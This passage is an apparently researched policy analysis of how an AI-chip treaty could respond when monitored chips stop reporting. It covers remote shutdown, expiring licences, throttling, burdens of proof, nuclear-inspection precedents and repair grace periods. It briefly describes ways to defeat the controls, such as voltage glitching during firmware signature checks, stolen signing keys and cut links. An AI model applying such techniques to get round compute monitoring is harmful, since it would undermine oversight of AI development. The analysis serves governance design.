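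Unlike a lock inside the chip, cutting the power does not depend on the chip's own security. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that because the draft gathers chips into monitored facilities, an operator could cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. They regard complete shutdown as reliable even where other methods leave doubt. That seems right if the operator cooperates or inspectors are standing next to the switch. But a state that had stopped the reports on purpose might refuse to cut the power, and the other parties would then need a method that worked without its help.

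Article VII appears to offer an automatic shutdown, since it permits remote deactivation. But if deactivation means sending a command, the owner could block it, as Petrie and colleagues warn. The command would be especially unlikely to reach a site that stopped reporting because somebody cut the cable. The clause would be much stronger if negotiators used licences that expire. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the draft includes kill-switches but not firmware-based licensing.

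Scher and colleagues do not trust remote monitoring of today's chips because they think current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass the monitoring.

Similar flaws could defeat a licence. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on firmware, in which the attacker loads altered code and disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the code's signature. If the chip isn't protected against this, the check can wrongly pass. Petrie thought physical attacks might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. But if a state did manage it, automatic shutdown would stop honest states' chips but not the cheating state's.

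Stronger locks will not be available soon. Ansari counts enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature mechanisms. Even a requirement to track chips' locations is still disputed in the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives had privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them. In November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that might be included in the Senate's annual defence bill. A lock that can disable a chip would probably meet more resistance than location tracking.

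### Hospitals and other bystanders

Much of the harm from a shutdown would fall on people with no part in the dispute. The same data centre might host a hospital's scan-reading software, a bank's fraud checks and a prohibited training run. If every chip there stops, the hospital and the bank lose those services too.

The power-off paragraph in Article VII makes no exception for such users. Article IV allows special permissions for medical technology, but these relax the limits on training new models and would not keep a hospital's existing system running. Article VII does let the Technical Body treat facilities differently if they are sensitive for national security, which might mean more automated verification and less access for foreign inspectors. That protects secrets, but it would make a military site more dependent on automated reports and so more exposed to a shutdown when they failed.

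The baseline ruleset addresses this problem most directly. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee that some computing is always allowed. Chips might keep working in clusters too small to be dangerous, provided they could confirm that little data was passing in or out of their cluster. With a baseline of 16 H100s, for instance, a cheat would need about two years to reach the draft agreement's training limit. Authorities could also sign particular programs as safe in advance, such as one AI model with certain safeguards in place. A hospital's program for reading scans might qualify, and it would then run on chips whose licence had expired.

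Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology. Its permanence is also a weakness. If someone found a way to train a forbidden model under the baseline rules, the approvers could not reliably fix this, because they could not force users to install a correction. A model that looked safe when the authorities signed it might also turn out to be dangerous years later. The level is difficult to choose as well. Aarne and Petrie observe that a generous baseline would weaken the control the licence is supposed to provide, while a very strict one would be almost the same as none.

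A treaty could also separate chips by purpose. Aarne and Petrie suggest that expiry and the approvers' veto might apply only to chips used for AI research and development. Chips that serve the public, particularly in critical systems, would run under a baseline that prevents their use for that research. This would help the hospital if its software ran on chips reserved for serving the public.

Throttling, which slows a chip or removes some of its abilities, is less drastic than a shutdown. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences that grant each chip a fixed budget of computation, and allows for either a shutdown or a severe slowdown when the budget runs out. A general slowdown only delays a prohibited run. If 10,000 chips ran at a tenth of their normal speed, a run that would have taken 28 hours would take about 12 days.

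It may be better to restrict only what training needs. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could limit one capability, such as memory transfers, without limiting others. Article VII of the draft agreement lets the Technical Body restrict the speed of connections between chips. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 methods, training a model needed much faster connections than using a finished one. Slow connections could therefore block large-scale training while still letting a hospital use its existing model to read scans.

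A treaty might use these responses in stages, slowing the connections after the first missed deadline and stopping the chips only if reports did not resume. The restriction would have to operate inside the hardware, because an operator could replace a slow cable at a site that inspectors could not reach. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to study how users might get round throttling on current chips. The approach also assumes that running existing models is fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence. As systems become more capable, that assumption becomes weaker, and so does the case for leaving them running at a site that has stopped reporting.

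US legislators have proposed a domestic version of this choice. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. However, an official would have to give the order, and the bill concerns models rather than chips.

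### Who can switch off whose chips

Under the draft agreement, the United States or China could veto an order to power off its own hardware. Expiring licences can reverse the default, so that the chips stop unless the signers agree to keep them running. Whether this works depends on how many signatures a licence needs.

Suppose the United States and China are the only signers of chip licences. If either signature is enough, each can keep licensing its own chips after they stop reporting, so they never shut down. If a licence needs both signatures, each can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, even when no reports are missing. With three signers, a treaty could require two signatures. No state could then license its own non-reporting chips or shut down a rival's chips alone, but any two could still act together against the third.

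Aarne and Petrie suggest the single-signature version as a safeguard against abuse, since every signer would have to agree before anyone's devices stopped. This would protect a major state with a signing key from its rivals, but it would also make automatic shutdown useless against that state, which could simply refuse to agree. Smaller states without a key could still have their devices shut down against their will, which might make them reluctant to join.

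The same problem arises when the approvers have to renew the rules for everyone. One of them could refuse to sign until the others made concessions, and its leverage would grow as the expiry date approached. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if the approver has secretly found a way to bypass the lock on its own chips. It could then let everyone else's chips shut down while its own kept working.

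Their main answer is to allow extensions. If some fraction of the approvers can prolong the current rules, one holdout cannot stop the whole system. But the right fraction is hard to choose. If one approver's signature is enough, that approver might publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If an extension needs a majority of three blocs, two of them can make demands of the third. Extending the general rules should also not extend the licences of individual sites, or a site that has stopped reporting would keep running.

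Aarne and Petrie offer two remedies for secret extensions besides requiring more signatures. First, the chips could attest which version of the rules they are running, but this would not work for chips that have stopped reporting, which a state could claim were lost in transit. Second, each approver's signing key could be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbers or time-stamps everything it signs, which would prevent the approver from issuing two conflicting versions. They leave the details of this second system to further research.

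Outsiders could also interfere. In a 2025 paper, Petrie considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the signing keys, so that no chip could ever receive another licence. Encrypted backups in several countries would make this much harder. An attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, which would keep a site running indefinitely after it stopped reporting. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft would not unlock them all.

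The easiest attack may be to cut the connection. A saboteur who kept a site offline for longer than its licences lasted could stop the chips without stealing a key. Longer licences and deliveries by satellite or courier would make that harder. Courier delivery is better protection than a longer licence, because the signer can still withhold a delivery when reports are missing, whereas a longer licence is already inside the chip.

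## Treating silence as a presumed violation

Shutting down the chips limits the danger, but the other parties still have to decide what to conclude about the host state, perhaps on very little evidence. Courts handle similar problems with presumptions. Once someone proves one fact, the court treats a second fact as true until someone disproves it. Many countries, for example, presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead. The family does not have to find a body, and the presumption ends if the person comes home.

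Under this rule, once it is proven that no valid report arrived by the deadline, the monitored state is presumed to have broken the treaty. The state can rebut this presumption by proving an innocent cause.

### What each side would have to prove

The verifier would first have to show that a report was due from particular chips and that no valid one arrived in time. It should also have to show that its own equipment was working. Normal reports from other countries that day would usually be enough to show this.

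The burden of proof then passes to the monitored state, and negotiators could make it light or heavy. With a light burden, the state only has to support a credible explanation with some evidence, such as a repair record and a damaged cable, and the accusers must then disprove the explanation. With a heavy burden, the state has to persuade the decision-maker that an innocent cause is more likely than not.

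This choice matters most when nobody can find out what happened. If the odds of cheating are about even, as in the worked example, and the state blames a network fault that inspectors can neither confirm nor refute, the state would probably win under the light burden and lose under the heavy one.

The state could try to prove why the reports stopped or what the chips were doing in the meantime, but proving one often doesn't prove the other. An operator can use an accidental cable break to start a forbidden training run. A state might also not know why its reports stopped but have power readings showing that the chips were off.

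| Evidence | Does it explain the silence? | Does it show what the chips did? |
|---|---|---|
| A broken cable that an inspector has examined | Yes, unless someone cut it on purpose | No |
| The grid operator's record of a power cut | Yes, if the cut was accidental | Only if the site had no other supply |
| A separate meter showing no power to the chips | No | Yes, they were not computing |
| Signed records that the chips stored during the gap | Partly, since they point to a fault in the link | Yes, if the records are complete |

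Whether the state can rebut the presumption therefore depends on what the treaty presumes. The broken cable may be a full answer if the treaty presumes only that the state failed in its duty to report, but it is not enough if the treaty presumes forbidden training.

A treaty would also have to say what happens if the state fails to rebut the presumption. The consequences might start with extra inspections at the state's expense and rise to sanctions or a cut in the number of chips it may run. Another possibility is for the verifier to assume that the silent chips had worked on one large training run for the whole gap, and count that computation against the cap. If the 10,000 chips that would need 28 hours to reach the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues went silent for seven hours, a quarter of that limit would count as used.

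The verifier would have to add the gaps together, because an operator could pause a forbidden run and resume it during the next outage. But a compliant site that lost contact for half an hour a week would accumulate 26 hours a year, almost enough for a presumed violation. The rule would work only if later evidence, such as power readings or stored records, could cancel hours already counted.

### The duty to report and the limits on AI

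A treaty with chip reports would oblige states at least to keep training runs below the cap and to deliver reports showing that they had. Missing reports are almost enough to prove a breach of the reporting obligation, and the only remaining question is whether the state has an excuse. To prove a breach of the cap, the accusers would also have to show that the chips were running, that they were training a model, and that the training exceeded the cap.

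British drink-driving law similarly makes it a separate offence for a driver to refuse to give a breath sample at a police station without a reasonable excuse. The court does not have to find that the driver was drunk. The maximum penalties are much the same as for drink-driving, so a drunk driver gains little by refusing.

A treaty could punish unexplained silence on the same principle. The parties would then not have to accuse a state of building a forbidden AI system, a charge that could lead to war, when they know only that its reports stopped. The penalty would have to be substantial, or a state might accept it in order to carry out a secret training run. SALT II, the 1979 treaty on nuclear missiles, instead prohibited only "deliberate denial" of missile data, so an accuser had to prove intent.

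### Mines in the Corfu Channel

International law already has a precedent on proof when one state controls the territory and the evidence. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to court, although it had no witness who had seen anyone lay the mines.

In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain first argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. The International Court of Justice rejected this because the evidence was not certain enough for so serious a charge. Britain's alternative argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

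The International Court of Justice held that the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for anyone else, the Court allowed the injured state "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

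Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired on British warships there a few months earlier. Experts the Court sent to the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court found that Albania had known of the danger and failed to warn the ships, and held it responsible. It added that a state in this position cannot simply reply that it knows nothing and may, up to a point, have to explain what inquiries it has made.

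Under this reasoning, missing chip reports would not shift the burden of proof unless the treaty expressly provided for it. Without such a clause, the other parties could still build a circumstantial case, for example by showing that the site kept drawing full power, that its guards turned inspectors away, and that the reports stopped just after a large delivery of training data. The judgment also fits the distinction between the two obligations, since the Court rejected the more serious charge and upheld the lesser one.

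The comparison has a weakness. In 1946 everyone could see that something unlawful had happened, because mines had damaged two ships and killed people. When chips stop reporting, the other parties may not know whether any forbidden training took place.

### Faults beyond a state's control

If silence breaches the duty to report, a state with a genuine technical fault would need an excuse. The general excuse is force majeure, set out in Article 23 of the articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them as a statement of customary law.

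Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. Greater difficulty or expense is not enough. The state loses the excuse if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. The state must prove all of this.

An earthquake that cut every link to a data centre would probably excuse the silence. A storm that cut one of two cables would not, because the operator could have sent the reports through the other. An expired certificate would not either, because someone forgot to renew it. Sabotage by outsiders is harder to judge, because the attack may have been beyond the state's control, but the state may also have protected the site poorly.

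Ordinary hardware failure fits Article 23 worst, because an operator who expects about five failures a day among 10,000 chips can hardly call them unforeseen. If a treaty required a report from every chip and relied on Article 23 alone for excuses, honest states would break it daily. The drafters would need to write a more generous list of accepted causes and set a tolerated rate of loss.

The excuse lasts only until engineers restore the link, after which the state must report again. It covers only the missing reports, so a flood does not excuse a forbidden training run that the operator carried out during it.

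### When nuclear inspectors cannot verify

The closest working precedent comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons have not diverted civilian nuclear material to build them. Most of these states have agreements based on INFCIRC/153, a model text from the early 1970s.

Under paragraph 19 of the model, the Agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, can act without finding that a state diverted anything. It need only find that the Agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. It may then report the matter to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, and in some cases suspend the state's nuclear assistance or its privileges as a member.

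An IAEA guide to safeguards explains that the same route applies when "technical or other circumstances" prevent verification. In principle, even a fault that raises no suspicion could send a case to the Security Council.

Paragraph 19 gives the state some protection. The Board must take account of how much assurance the existing safeguards have provided, and must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Even then, the Board "may" act but doesn't have to. This makes paragraph 19 milder than a presumed violation. The Board can respond to its own lack of knowledge without treating the gap as proof of guilt.

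North Korea was an early test. In 1992 the Agency's samples did not match what the country had declared about its plutonium, and North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites that might have explained the difference. In April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and separately found that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It reported both findings to the Security Council. In a later statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the Agency was still "unable to conclude that there has been no diversion". The Agency could keep the case open for years on that basis without proving that North Korea had built a bomb.

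The Agency used similar language about Iran. According to Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), the Agency reported that it could not provide "credible assurance" that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and so could not conclude that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. This is a weaker finding than concluding that some of the material was in military use.

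### The missing footage from Karaj

A later case of lost monitoring data comes from Iran. A workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA monitored it with four cameras under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the footage. The cameras kept recording, and Iran said it would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions.

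On 23 June 2021 an attack damaged the workshop. Iran called it sabotage, blamed Israel, and then took down all four cameras. Inspectors examined the cameras in September and found one destroyed and another badly damaged. The destroyed camera's storage unit was missing.

Iran said its security and judicial authorities were still investigating. It refused to let inspectors install new cameras at Karaj, arguing that an agreement it had made with the Agency that month did not cover the site. Iranian officials also suggested the saboteurs might have exploited the cameras, which the Agency firmly denied. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, called the footage's disappearance strange and asked for an explanation.

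New cameras went up in December, but nobody could recover a record of the intervening months. In November *The Wall Street Journal* had reported, citing diplomats, that the workshop was making centrifuge parts again.

The Agency had lost continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happens to equipment or material between inspections. As long as cameras and seals supply that record, inspectors can rely on their last count. Once the record breaks, they have to count again, and they may never learn whether something left the building during the gap. A centrifuge part is small enough that someone could move it to a secret plant without satellites detecting it.

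In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras. Grossi warned that after three or four weeks the Agency could not restore its continuity of knowledge. In September the Agency reported that any new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would remain uncertain. By 2025 it had concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made.

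It did not conclude that Iran had sent any of them to a secret plant. The missing footage may not have breached Iran's safeguards agreement. The workshop held no nuclear material, and the cameras were there under the 2015 deal, which Iran said it could stop applying because the United States had abandoned it. Paragraph 19 concerns nuclear material, so it did not clearly cover footage of centrifuge parts. An AI treaty could have a similar gap if it required reports from chips but made the supporting cameras and power meters voluntary.

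The Board did invoke paragraph 19 on 12 June 2025, over a different problem. By 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, it found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared sites was non-compliance. It also found that the Agency's inability to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted raised questions for the Security Council. Yet the Agency had reported less than two weeks earlier that it had no credible indications of a continuing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme.

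Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran accused the Agency of helping to justify the attack, but Israel had prepared it long before the vote. The bombing then caused a far more serious loss of monitoring. In November 2025 the Agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the nuclear material at the bombed sites. It had last estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. The Agency called a new check long overdue, but again did not say that Iran had diverted the material.

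Iran argued that no agreed procedure existed for inspecting sites that another country had bombed. Force majeure might well excuse a state for the first weeks after such an attack, but the excuse weakens once the state could safely admit inspectors and declines to. A data centre could also be bombed, so a presumption for AI chips should treat the original loss of reports separately from any later refusal to let the verifier repair the system.

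### Assumed aims and credible evidence

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues already contains a presumption, although it concerns a developer's purpose. Under Article II, paragraph 2(a), AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it violates the limits in Article IV and the Coalition Technical Body has not explicitly authorised it.

Under the clause, accusers do not have to prove a laboratory's intent. That is reasonable if a large enough training run is dangerous whatever its purpose, and the draft is meant to prevent accidents as well as deliberate attempts. But the clause has no provision for rebuttal. A state that trained an oversized model only to forecast the weather apparently could not defend itself by proving that purpose. It would have needed an exemption, which Article IV allows the Technical Body to grant in advance.

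Missing reports alone would not trigger the clause, because it applies only to work that violates the limits, and silence doesn't show that any such work took place. But if a treaty also presumed that silent chips had exceeded the cap, Article II would add a presumption that the work had the forbidden aim, and a broken network link could be treated as an attempt to build superintelligence. Drafters could prevent this by applying Article II only to training runs that the accusers have proved by means other than the missing reports.

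This matters because Article XII allows protective actions on "credible evidence" of such an attempt. These include measures short of military strikes, such as cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies a party should try measures such as sanctions first. The party can apparently decide for itself whether the evidence is credible.

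Silence alone should not meet that standard. In Corfu Channel the Court required more certainty for graver charges, and few charges between states could be graver than one that permits an air strike. Even when a whole site goes silent, the state may well be honest. The case for a violation would be much stronger if the silent site also drew full power, its owners refused inspection, and an informant described a large training run, because each of those facts would be evidence about the training itself.

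In a crisis, governments might not wait for such evidence. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A treaty could restrain them by stating that missing reports alone are never credible evidence under Article XII. A cheating state might then try to block every other source of evidence. The treaty could therefore let the parties count a refusal to admit inspectors as further evidence, provided the inspectors could enter safely.

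Article IV treats withheld information more leniently. A state that wants to carry out a medium-sized training run must first give the Technical Body's staff access to its code and data. If it does not give enough access, the Technical Body may refuse permission. The Technical Body does not have to presume that the run would have been illegal, and the state loses only the chance to carry out that run.

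### What a failed check means in US law

US lawmakers face a smaller version of this problem in the Chip Security Act, whose location checks are meant to catch the smuggling of exported AI chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) sets out a version of the act, dated 28 June 2026, for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

Under that text, the Commerce Department would have a year to issue a final rule. The rule "may include" a duty to tell the department whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. It would have to account for the reasonable time needed to verify or repair the mechanism. Reportable failures would include signs that someone had tampered with the mechanism or tried to deceive it.

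A failed check would lead to a report and probably an investigation, but the owner would not be presumed to have smuggled the chip. If the department adopted the reporting duty, a company that concealed a failure would break export law even if its chips had never moved. The department could also check a chip's location and owner for itself and demand information from the companies involved. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

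A failed check need not involve a signal from the chip, because the bill's text also accepts periodic audits and, from companies that the department considers reliable, periodic statements that all chips are accounted for. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits could give smugglers time to move incriminating items before the auditors arrive, and wants random or short-notice inspections. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is practical and applies equally to inspections after a blackout. As of mid-November 2026, Rehman expected the bill's final text in December.

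The US government can manage without a presumption of violation partly because it can demand records from exporters, fine them and refuse their next licence. A treaty body has no such power over the United States or China, so it may need to put the burden of proof on them to get any answer.

### Proving a fault without giving away secrets

That burden could be unfair to an honest state. To prove that a network failure was genuine, it might have to show its rivals the site's network plans, security logs and repair records. The rivals could learn from these which programs run there, or which single cable to cut in a war. A state with secret but permitted military work might prefer to say nothing and accept the presumption of a violation.

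Iraq shows the danger of presuming a violation when evidence is missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock that summer, and later could not produce enough records to prove it. In February 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, warned against assuming that weapons existed merely because they were unaccounted for. The United States and its allies invaded the following month, and American investigators found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein later told his interrogators that he had been hiding Iraq's weakness from Iran.

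Supporters of a presumption can reply that states would know the rule before they joined and could agree on evidence that reveals little. A power meter can show that chips were off without revealing what they do when they are on. A state could also send the verifier a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its maintenance log, which reveals nothing about the log's contents. In a dispute, a neutral inspector could read the log and check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten it since. Nuclear inspectors already use a similar compromise called managed access, in which a state may cover sensitive equipment while inspectors look at the rest.

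These methods would help most with ordinary faults. A fingerprint shows that a log is unchanged, but not that its author told the truth. A power meter cannot show that a site complied if it was busy with secret military work when its reports failed. Someone would have to examine the work itself to resolve the doubt.

The Corfu Channel judgment offers some guidance on how to interpret a refusal to disclose information. Britain withheld naval orders that the Court had asked to see, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves supported. It could do so because it had a good deal of evidence about the events. A verifier facing a silent data centre might have almost none, and if secrecy were a complete excuse, every cheat would claim it. The treaty could let the state keep its secret and not treat the refusal as proof of forbidden training,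 but require the chips to stay off until reports resumed.

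## Grace periods for repair

Most missing reports will probably have ordinary causes that an engineer can fix, so a treaty might first allow a fixed time for repairs. Governments already have similar rules for fishing boats and trucks, and their terms are exact enough to show what an AI treaty would have to specify. A grace period is riskier for AI, however, because a large data centre could finish a prohibited training run in a few unobserved days, while a boat can catch only a limited number of fish in that time.

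### Broken trackers on boats and broken loggers in trucks

The European Union requires fishing boats to carry a device that automatically reports their position, so that the authorities can see whether they enter restricted waters. A document from the IATTC, the commission that manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, gives the normal interval between reports as two hours, falling to 30 minutes in July 2027. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since 10 January 2026, sets the rules for a failed device. The captain must report the boat's position another way at least every four hours. A boat already at sea can keep fishing, but once in port it must stay there until the national authorities confirm that the device works. They can make exceptions, such as letting the boat sail elsewhere for repairs. A captain who misses the manual reports must send them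 immediately or return to port.

The United States limits the hours truck drivers may work, and an electronic logging device connected to the engine records when they drive. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *ELD Malfunctions and Data Diagnostic Events FAQs* (2022) separates brief glitches from malfunctions. Taking more than a minute to power up is a glitch, while lacking power for a total of 30 minutes of driving in 24 hours, or having a clock more than ten minutes wrong, is a malfunction. If a malfunction stops the device from recording hours accurately, the driver switches to paper records. The company has eight days to fix the device, under the regulation reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§395.34 ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events* (2026).

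| | EU fishing boats | US trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | The captain notices the fault or receives an alert, whichever comes first | The company discovers the fault or hears of it from the driver, whichever comes first |
| Notice | The authorities alert the captain after 12 silent hours | The driver tells the company in writing within 24 hours |
| Substitute reports | Positions sent by hand at least every 4 hours | Paper records of hours |
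| Activity during the fault | The boat may finish its trip but not start another | The truck may keep driving |
| Repair deadline | None, but the boat waits in port | 8 days, unless the agency allows more |
| Missing records | The captain sends overdue catch records as soon as an alert arrives | The driver reconstructs that day and the previous seven, unless the records survive |
| Repeated faults | More than three silences in a calendar year lead to a device check and a tampering investigation | No yearly limit |

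### When the clock starts and who must hear about the fault

For chips, safety depends on the time since the last valid report, because nobody has observed them since then. Suppose a site reports once a day and its link fails a minute after a report. If the grace period began only at the next deadline, the chips could already have computed unobserved for almost 24 hours. More frequent reports shorten this gap. With positions due every two hours, the European authorities must act after about six missed reports.

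A treaty could set two time limits. The time allowed for repairs could start when the operator discovers the fault, as it does for trucks, and the limit on unobserved computing could start from the last valid report.

A truck driver reports a malfunction to an employer, and the government may never learn of it unless the company asks for more time or an inspector stops the truck. Under a treaty, the operator's notice would have to reach the verifier, probably within hours, by a route that did not depend on the broken link. The notice should give the number of silent chips, the suspected cause and the expected repair time. The American form for requesting an extension is a useful model. It requires the make, model and serial number of each device, the date and place of each malfunction, and what the company has done about it. A state that said nothing until the verifier asked could lose some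 or all of its grace period.

Sometimes a third party breaks the link. Succorfish, a British supplier of trackers for inshore fishing boats, stopped forwarding the boats' positions to the regulator because it had no contract with the regulator for the service. According to FiskerForum, the company said it would resume only under a formal agreement, although boat owners could still see their own positions through its software. Through no fault of the owners, many boats no longer met the conditions of their local permits. A treaty should specify whether a dispute like this counts as a fault. It should allow little extra time for one, since a state could usually end the dispute by paying the supplier.

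### Substitute reports

The fishing and trucking rules both accept weaker evidence for a while. A captain who sends positions by hand could lie. Even if the captain reports honestly, a boat travelling at ten knots could go 20 nautical miles into closed waters and come back in the four hours between reports. The EU regulation requires the authorities to store manual positions so that anyone can tell them apart from automatic ones. An AI treaty should require the same, so that nobody later mistakes an operator's typed statement for a signed report.

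The best substitute for a missing report would be the usual signed report sent another way, by satellite or courier. If the chips could not sign anything, the verifier could use other methods in Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues. In one, the operator declares which jobs the chips ran, and the Coalition Technical Body arranges for some of them to be run again. If a repeated job produces the declared result, the job was probably real. But the chips may also have run undeclared jobs, so the declared jobs would have to account for all the time the chips were not reporting.

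The rule that lets a boat finish its trip but not start another could also apply to data centres. Jobs that the operator declared before the fault could finish, but new ones would have to wait. This would be hard to enforce, because the missing reports would have shown which job was running. It is safer to limit how much the chips that have stopped reporting can compute.

### How much computing fits into a repair

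The largest amount of computing that chips can do during a gap is:

number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds of silence

Article II of the draft gives an H100's speed as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs operate well below this speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent of full speed for Llama 3, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 10,000 chips perform about 3.96 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 253,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. 100,000 chips reach the limit in about seven hours.

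The earlier figure of 28 hours for 10,000 chips comes from Scher and colleagues' less cautious assumptions about the difficulties a cheat would face. They assume 50 per cent use and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and together these make the run 2.5 times as fast. The draft counts operations in the developer's number format if that gives the higher total, so 8-bit training would still be subject to the cap and would reach it sooner.

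The draft also has a lower limit, 10²³ operations, for further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that were each trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them free to download. A cheat would have good reason to start from one of these, and would then reach the limit in a tenth of the time.

| Silent H100s | New model, 16-bit at 40% | New model, 8-bit at 50% | Existing model, 16-bit at 40% |
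|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 293 days | 117 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 2.9 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes |

These times assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips, which becomes less realistic as the number of chips grows. But a cheat would have reached the limit by the end of these times, so a safe grace period would have to be much shorter.

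The eight-day trucking deadline would be far too long for a large site. In that time, 10,000 chips could perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the limit for a new model. Even in 12 hours, after which European authorities must contact a boat that has stopped reporting, they could perform 1.7 × 10²³, more than the limit for an existing model. But 100 chips running for eight days would use less than 3 per cent of the new-model limit and about 27 per cent of the existing-model limit.

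No single grace period can therefore suit every site. Either the period must be shorter when more chips stop reporting, or the chips must be idle until reports resume. The count of chips should be in H100-equivalents, the draft's unit of computing power, because newer chips are faster.

An operator could also switch off most of the chips and keep a few running, for example to support a hospital's software. Suppose a treaty capped unreported computing during an outage at a tenth of the new-model limit. During an eight-day repair, the operator could run about 366 chips at the slower rate, or 146 if the verifier assumed the faster one. The verifier would need a separate power meter or an on-site inspector to confirm that the other chips were off. This should be fairly easy with a meter, because 366 chips are less than 4 per cent of a 10,000-chip site.

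If all the chips are verifiably off, a long repair poses no danger. The grace period then protects the state from an accusation, and the operator loses computing time during the delay.

### The deadlines in Article XI

The draft's dispute procedure allows 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. These limits start when somebody complains, which could be some time after the reports stop, and they do not apply to the chips, so they are not a grace period for repair.

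At the slower rate, 10,000 unobserved chips could perform about 5.1 × 10²³ operations in 36 hours, about half the new-model limit, and about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in five days. A state could therefore finish the run it was asked about and still answer on time. A site would need about 5,900 H100s to reach the limit in five days, or about 2,300 at the faster rate.

Scher and colleagues adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for clarification. They shortened the limit to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they acknowledge that this may still be too long.

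If the clarification does not settle the matter, the concerned party can request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council agrees, the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during those 24 hours, but someone could still send a trained model out over a network. Even if the Council decided instantly, the inspectors would arrive at least six days after the complaint. The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each party's territory, so a state with many data centres could have more site-wide faults than inspections. The resident inspectors allowed under Article VII would be much quicker.

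Scher and colleagues hoped these deadlines would be short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before taking protective action. But a rival might not wait if it calculated that a training run would finish before the answer was due. Negotiators could fix this by requiring the chips to stop after a few hours while still giving the state its five days to explain.

### How long repairs really take

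No treaty-monitored chips exist, so nobody has measured how long they take to repair. Other outages suggest that repair times vary widely. On 4 October 2021 a faulty command during routine maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. Engineers had to go to the sites in person, where security measures slowed them down. Sealed chip enclosures would probably cause similar delays.

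Physical damage takes longer to repair. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 broke Tonga's only undersea cable to the outside world, and fixing it took about five weeks. After a fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025, many public services were still down a month later.

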